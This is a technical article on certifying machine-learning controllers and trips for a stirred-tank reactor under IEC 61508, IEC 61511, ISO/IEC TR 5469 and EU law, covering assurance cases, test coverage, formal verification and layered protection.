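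Informal changes are riskier with a learned controller. When an engineer doubles one PID gain, another engineer can see what changed and work out the effect, but nobody can do this for a retrained network. A new policy therefore needs a formal review, even if the supplier calls it a minor update. Changes to the reward, the limits on the policy's actions or the range of feeds it may handle also need one.

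The review should include the layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Under the first edition, the specification for a trip has to state the assumed sources of demand and how often demands will occur. If the plant assumed 0.1 demands a year for a PID loop and then installs a policy without changing the specification, nobody has checked that the trip is still good enough. The same applies if the plant bases its figure on tests of version 3 of the policy and then installs version 4.

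A policy retrained every night, like the controller in the cooling plants run by Luo and colleagues, would need 365 reviews a year. A plant could instead approve the retraining procedure, including a fixed acceptance test and automatic rejection of any version that fails it. The LOPA would then have to use the failure rate of policies that pass the test. For the reactor, that rate would probably be much higher than the rate the plant could eventually show for one frozen policy.

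Access control also matters, because anyone who can replace the file containing the network's weights can change how the reactor behaves. According to Kenexis, the second edition requires a security risk assessment for the SIS. The policy is outside the SIS, but if someone deliberately altered it, it could place demands on the SIS far more often than any frequency used in the LOPA.

After a change, the number of trips is a simple check on the assumed rate of dangerous excursions. If the true rate were 0.1 a year, the chance of two or more in the first year would be about one in 200. A plant that assumed this rate and sees two trips should stop relying on the assumption and return the valve to the PID loop until it understands the cause. If the assumed rate were one a year, two or more would occur by chance in about one year in four, so two trips would be little evidence about whether the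 assumption was wrong.

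## Whether a learned function can itself be certified for safety

The learned controller on the stirred tank can remain part of the ordinary control system as long as a conventional trip protects the vessel and the plant claims no dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the plant wants to claim a lower rate, or gives a learned function a protective job such as deciding when to stop the feed, the learned function must meet the requirements for safety software. For new safety devices, IEC 61511 refers developers to its parent standard, IEC 61508, whose methods suit programs that people specify and write line by line.

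### How IEC 61508 builds confidence in software

Software failures are systematic, so the standard concentrates on preventing and finding design faults. Developers start from the hazard analysis, which leads to requirements such as "when the temperature reaches 95 °C, close the feed valve and open the emergency cooling valve within two seconds". They turn each requirement into specifications for parts of the program, write the code, and test it at every level from the single module to the complete system. They also keep records that link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. An assessor can follow these links in both directions to find untested requirements and code that implements no requirement.

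The standard also lists techniques for each stage and grades them by SIL. The grades for test coverage, which measures how much of the program the tests run, show the pattern (HR means highly recommended, R recommended):

| Tests should cover all | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry points | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Statements | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Branches | R | R | HR | HR |
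| Conditions within each decision | R | R | R | HR |

A branch is a point where the program can take one of two paths, such as "if the temperature is at least 95 °C". A developer may omit a highly recommended technique but must justify the omission, as Omron's *Is it necessary to choose techniques and measures from those recommended* explains for the hardware part of the standard.

People other than the author review the work, and these reviewers must be more independent at higher SILs. After a change, the developers identify the affected parts of the program and retest them. The current software part, IEC (2010), also sets requirements for compilers, test programs and other tools, because a faulty tool can introduce a fault into a correct program.

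### Where a trained network fits and where it does not

Suppose a supplier replaces the trip program with a small neural network. Its inputs are the reactor temperature, the jacket temperature and the valve position. It has two layers of 64 units and one output, which stops the feed when it exceeds a threshold. Training sets 4,481 numbers, called weights here.

In January 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report on such cases, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces its text. One annex goes through the software techniques of IEC 61508 and considers how each applies to AI. Much of the trip passes without difficulty. The library that multiplies the numbers is ordinary software, and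 the usual coding rules and reviews apply to it. The problems begin with the weights:

| Step | Conventional trip | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Written rules | Mostly implicit in the training data or reward |
| Traceability | Each requirement leads to particular code | No requirement leads to a particular weight |
| Review | A reviewer can follow the logic | A reviewer can check the data and training, but not the meaning of 4,481 weights |
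| Coverage | Shows which logic the tests have run | One input runs almost all the code |
| Functional tests | Compare the output with the rule | Need some other source of right answers |
| Modification | Retest the affected parts | Retraining may affect every output |

The lack of traceability also makes it hard to address hazards one at a time. In a conventional program, developers can add a rule for a failed cooling pump and show that it doesn't change how the program handles a wrong charge. If they add pump failures to a network's training data, the network may also respond differently to wrong charges.

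Code coverage is not a meaningful measure of testing for a neural network because the network's code is a short loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative results with zero. A single input runs every statement and, with 128 units, will almost certainly take both branches. A supplier could report 100% statement and branch coverage after one test without learning how the network behaves on any other input.

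A much better test for a network this small is to try every possible input. If the trip rounds both temperatures to 0.1 °C between 0 and 150 °C, and the valve position to 1%, there are about 228 million inputs, which a computer can try in under four minutes at a million a second. This becomes impractical once the network also receives past readings, because ten successive temperatures already have about 6 × 10³¹ combinations.

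Even a complete test needs the right answer for every input. If a written rule supplies those answers, the plant could use the rule as the trip. If no rule exists, someone has to judge the outputs some other way. TR 5469 names reinforcement learning as a case where a reliable source of right answers is hard to build. It suggests comparing the system with a well-tested alternative, or changing the design so that the AI no longer influences the risk directly. The comparison has limited value for the reactor's policy, because the plant bought the policy to act differently from a PID loop, and a difference may be an improvement.

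The annex is unconvincing where it rates stateless design, in which a program remembers nothing between runs, as inappropriate for AI. A frozen network that sees only current readings is stateless, which is one of its most useful properties for testing.

The entry in the present standard's table is "artificial intelligence – fault correction", which is narrower than AI in general, and TR 5469 notes that it is under review. Some engineers, including those at Analog Devices in *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the standard as already ruling out AI above SIL 1. A less explicit obstacle for a learned trip is that its developers would have to justify departures from a large part of the standard's other techniques.

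### The scheme in TR 5469

TR 5469 covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that conventional safety functions protect, and as a tool for designing safety functions. It offers, as an example, a classification that combines the role of the AI with how well engineers can assure it. The roles are called usage levels:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example for the reactor |
|---|---|---|
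| A1 | Part of the safety system, able to decide automatically | A learned trip |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, unable to decide automatically | A network that reports drift in the trip's thermometer |
| B1 | Development tool for a function that can decide automatically | A program that generates the trip logic |
| B2 | Development tool, with no automatic decisions | A program that suggests test cases |
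| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The policy on the cooling valve |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A forecast of monthly steam costs |

The technology classes describe what assurance is possible. Existing safety standards are sufficient for class I. Class II needs additional methods to achieve the necessary risk reduction, and engineers can identify them. For class III, nobody knows a suitable set of methods. TR 5469 therefore gives no way to assure class III technology at levels A1 to C, while any class can be used at level D. Levels A1 to C also allow learning only during development, so a network that keeps learning in service has to be at level D.

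The reactor's policy belongs at level C because the trip has to act every time the policy overheats the tank. TR 5469 gives almost exactly this case as its example, an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. A supplier might prefer level D so that the policy can keep learning, but the independent trip isn't enough to justify it. Level D would require a separate mechanism that prevented the policy from causing such demands at all.

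The policy's class depends on its design. A small frozen network with a few current readings as inputs is plausibly class II, while a large one with a long memory may be class III. A PID loop whose gains came from reinforcement learning, like the one on Honeywell's water tank, can be class I, because engineers can analyse the gains with established methods. The software library that any of these networks is built on can also be class I. A supplier who advertises a "class I" component should therefore say which component it is.

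TR 5469 calls for appropriate additional requirements for a class II policy at level C. This goes further than IEC 61511, which sets no special requirements for how a supplier trains an ordinary controller. The plant is not obliged to follow a technical report, but doing so would be sensible here because the generic failure rate for control loops comes from experience with conventional loops.

A learned trip would be at level A1. It might detect unreacted feed building up at 65 °C, which the present trip cannot do, but training one to recognise 95 °C would make little sense. TR 5469 gives a comparable example, a warehouse robot that stops when something gets in its way. A network turns camera images into a map of distances, and conventional software determines from the map whether to stop. The same division would suit the reactor, with a network estimating the amount of unreacted feed and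 a written rule stopping the flow above, say, 200 kg. Only the estimate would then need the methods for class II.

TR 5469 classifies the robot's network as level A1 and class II but does not assign it a SIL. The example therefore shows how to organise the evidence, but not how much a SIL 2 trip would need.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

The 2010 edition has no such classes, but the third edition is due to introduce them. According to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1*, the 2025 draft applies to class I software, and to class II software in combination with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. It gives no such route for class III software. According to a note, the SIL concept can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a network as running on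 a SIL 2 processor even if nobody had assessed the network, so a buyer should check what the certificate covers.

As of early December 2026, voting on Part 1 and Part 2 has closed, but the third edition is not due until early 2027. The 2025 text was a committee draft for vote, and IEC (2025) recorded the result in May 2025. The final draft of the software part was registered on 1 June 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. IEC's (2026) summary of Part 1 lists a clarification on AI and software classes among the main changes, so the classes are evidently still in the final draft, although their exact wording may have changed.

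TS 22440 appears to be further behind. Members of the AI and functional-safety committees are developing it, and BSI describes the series as guidance on the risks, methods and architectures of safety functions that use AI. The third part, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. If the third edition of IEC 61508 comes out first, its route for class II will depend on an unfinished document. The third edition is also still a draft, so a supplier can currently claim only that a learned trip complies with the draft.

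### Structured safety arguments

Where the usual techniques do not fit, a developer can argue for safety in another way. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, concludes that alternative safety arguments will have to close the gap between AI methods and conventional standards. Such an argument, often called an assurance case, divides a broad claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. For a learned trip that detects unreacted feed, part of it might look like this:

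| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The tests include every known cause of build-up | A list that links each hazard to test episodes | A cause missing from the hazard analysis |
| The trip acts in time | 598 independent simulated demands without a miss | A wrong reaction model in the simulator |
| The plant stays within the tested conditions | A monitor on the inputs | Slow drift that looks normal |
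| The plant runs the version that passed | Checks on the weights and input scaling | An unrecorded change to an instrument |

The 598 demands would support a PFD of 0.005 at 95% confidence, which is enough for SIL 2 on that measure alone. A trip is much easier to test statistically than a continuous controller because it only has to work when a demand comes. But if an assessor is 95% confident in each of the four claims and the doubts are independent, their confidence in all four together is only 81%.

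On the first claim, TR 5469 adds that the test data for each hazard should cover the reasonable variations of the situations that cause it, and be large and diverse enough. Developers should also check that small, expected variations in the inputs don't change the result. For moderately strict requirements, one suggested measure is pairwise coverage, in which every pair of values of the important conditions appears in some test. If an engineer allows four values for each of the reactor's six operating conditions, there are 4,096 combinations but only 240 pairs, and about 20 well-chosen tests can include every pair. Those tests could still miss a fault that occurs only when warm water, strong feed and a sticking valve are present together, so stricter requirements call for covering combinations of three or more values.

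An assurance case can deal with a network of any size because it does not depend on understanding every weight, but for the same reason it does not prove anything about the network mathematically. It is useful because it makes each assumption visible, so that an assessor can challenge it. The IET groups the evidence under ten "pillars of assurance", including hazard analysis, data, human factors and maintenance, but warns that there is no consensus yet on good practice and that following its guidance may not be enough to comply with the law.

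### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification does prove something mathematically: that a network has a stated property for every input in a given range. Consider a tiny policy with two units, which sets the cooling valve, in per cent, according to the temperature T:

u = 40 + 5·max(0, T − 80) − 8·max(0, T − 86)

Suppose the valve must be at least 60% open whenever the tank is between 86 and 90 °C. Tests at 86, 87, 88 and 89 °C pass, with openings of 70, 67, 64 and 61%. The learned function is a straight line over this range, so the smallest opening must be at one end. A verifier uses this to check 90 °C, finds an opening of 58%, and reports the violation.

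Each unit in a network of this type is either active or inactive, and each combination gives a different linear formula. Ten units have up to 1,024 combinations, and the 128 units of the trip network have up to about 3 × 10³⁸. Verification programs can rule out most combinations without checking them individually, but the computation can still grow very quickly with network size. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified properties of 300-unit networks from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Later programs handle much larger networks, but often verify them only for small regions around particular inputs. The trip network is small enough for this kind of proof to be realistic.

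TR 5469 gives a more pessimistic assessment, that formal proof is hardly possible for a whole AI application. The two assessments are compatible, because a proof about a network leaves out most of the application. It cannot show that the thermometer is accurate or that a 60% opening provides enough cooling once the jacket is fouled. To prove that a policy keeps the tank below 90 °C all day, a verifier would also need a model of the tank and have to track the possible temperatures through 1,440 decisions. Small uncertainties at each step can accumulate until the calculated temperature range is too wide to be useful.

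Proofs suit a trip better than a controller because a property such as "always stop the feed when the estimate exceeds 200 kg" concerns a single decision. It is harder to show that a learned trip's estimate is correct, and a proof can show this only relative to a model of the reaction.

### Keeping learned functions out, or adding protection around them

The case for keeping learning out of safety systems is strong where engineers can specify the function. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the car industry's safety standard, recommended different requirements depending on whether a function can be specified. Nobody can write a complete rule for how a car should recognise pedestrians in an image, but a temperature trip only has to compare a reading with a limit. Estimating the build-up of unreacted feed may not need learning either. If 10 kg of feed enters a tank each minute and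 the heat leaving the tank corresponds to 8 kg reacting, 120 kg accumulates in an hour. A conventional program can do this calculation, so a learned estimate would have to be clearly better to justify the extra work of assuring it.

A reactor also usually has a simple safe response, such as stopping the feed and applying full cooling. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, presented voting among several networks as the option for cases with neither a conventional backup nor a safe limit on the actions, but the stirred tank has both.

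A further objection is that a learned trip is not independent of a learned policy trained in the same simulator, because both share the simulator's errors. If 5% of demands come from conditions that the simulator leaves out, and the trip misses all of them, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is at least 0.05. That limits it to SIL 1, however well it performs in simulation. The actual share of such demands could be much higher than 5%, because the policy is most likely to fail and create a demand in those conditions.

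Objections to learned safety functions need not be permanent, and supporters can point to programmable controllers as a precedent. When these controllers arrived in the 1980s, many safety engineers doubted that they could replace relays. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, lists their objections: software was harder to understand and verify, its faults could stay hidden for years, and people could change it too easily. Industry eventually developed methods for using software safely, and the new systems brought better diagnostics and could detect more kinds of hazard. However, those methods relied on people being able to write and trace the software's requirements, which they cannot do for a trained network.

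One compromise is to surround the learned function with conventional protection. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) describes an additional monitoring function as a popular safety measure. In the reactor, the learned build-up detector could be allowed to stop the feed but not to block or delay the conventional trip at 95 °C. Suppose build-up would otherwise cause an accident once in 50 years and the detector catches 80% of cases in time. Accidents from build-up would then occur once in 250 years. If the detector misses every case, the plant is no worse off, provided that operators have not relaxed their other precautions.

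How this detector is classified depends on how much risk reduction the plant claims for it. If the risk is tolerable without the detector, it fits level C. If the plant needs the detector's fivefold reduction to reach its target, the detector's failure is critical to keeping the risk acceptable, and it should count as A1. IEC 61511 might still allow the claim without a SIL, because a plant can claim a risk reduction factor of up to 10 for its ordinary control system. The function would then need no SIL, but its learned part would still need to meet the additional requirements of class II.

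A detector that can only shut the plant down can still do harm, because each false alarm adds a restart. But if engineers restrict it to acting only when the conventional trip would, it adds nothing. On balance, the best first use for learning in reactor protection is an additional early detector for which the plant claims no credit. The conventional trip should stay in place, and the detector's record of hits and false alarms can provide evidence for any later claim.

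### Official guidance of December 2025

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance on AI in systems that control physical equipment, and its definition of machine learning includes reinforcement learning. The American cybersecurity agency CISA published it on 3 December 2025 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

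The guidance warns that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently. It adds that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It is not entirely clear how far this applies to a small network in a trip, but the guidance also notes that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants. It recommends providing fallbacks to conventional automation or manual control, setting thresholds for switching to them, and adding AI failures to existing safety procedures.

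The guidance also recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. An operator cannot sensibly approve each of the policy's 1,440 daily valve positions. The guidance suggests using safety thresholds, other sensors or changes of state to add points for human intervention, so approval could be required only when the policy would leave its normal operating range. The plant would still need an automatic fallback, because a tank heating at 1 °C a minute would cover half the distance from 80 to 90 °C while an operator took five minutes to decide.

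### What EU law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body, not the manufacturer alone, to assess safety components that have fully or partly "self-evolving" behaviour and use machine learning to perform safety functions. It is debatable whether a frozen network counts as self-evolving, because its behaviour was learned but no longer changes. The regulation would matter for a learned function that stops the tank's stirrer when someone opens a guard. Protecting the vessel from excessive pressure falls under the separate Pressure Equipment Directive.

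The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, including the Pressure Equipment Directive, and the product needs independent assessment. A learned trip that a supplier sells to protect pressure vessels could well qualify. The supplier would then need risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, logs, human oversight, and evidence of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act also treats a component as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property, even if it performs no safety function. This is broader than the approach of IEC 61508, and could include a learned controller built into a regulated product. A separate list of high-risk systems covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical production as such.

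The Act, as adopted in 2024, set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for the uses on that list and 2 August 2027 for safety components of regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Suppliers should check the current consolidated text for the dates in force.

Compliance with IEC 61508 does not automatically satisfy these laws. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) explains that the standard is not harmonised under any EU product directive, so following it creates no legal presumption of conformity. A manufacturer can still use compliance as evidence. A learned trip's hazard analysis, test results and change records could therefore support both the safety assessment and the legal one, but the supplier would have to show separately that this evidence meets each law's requirements.
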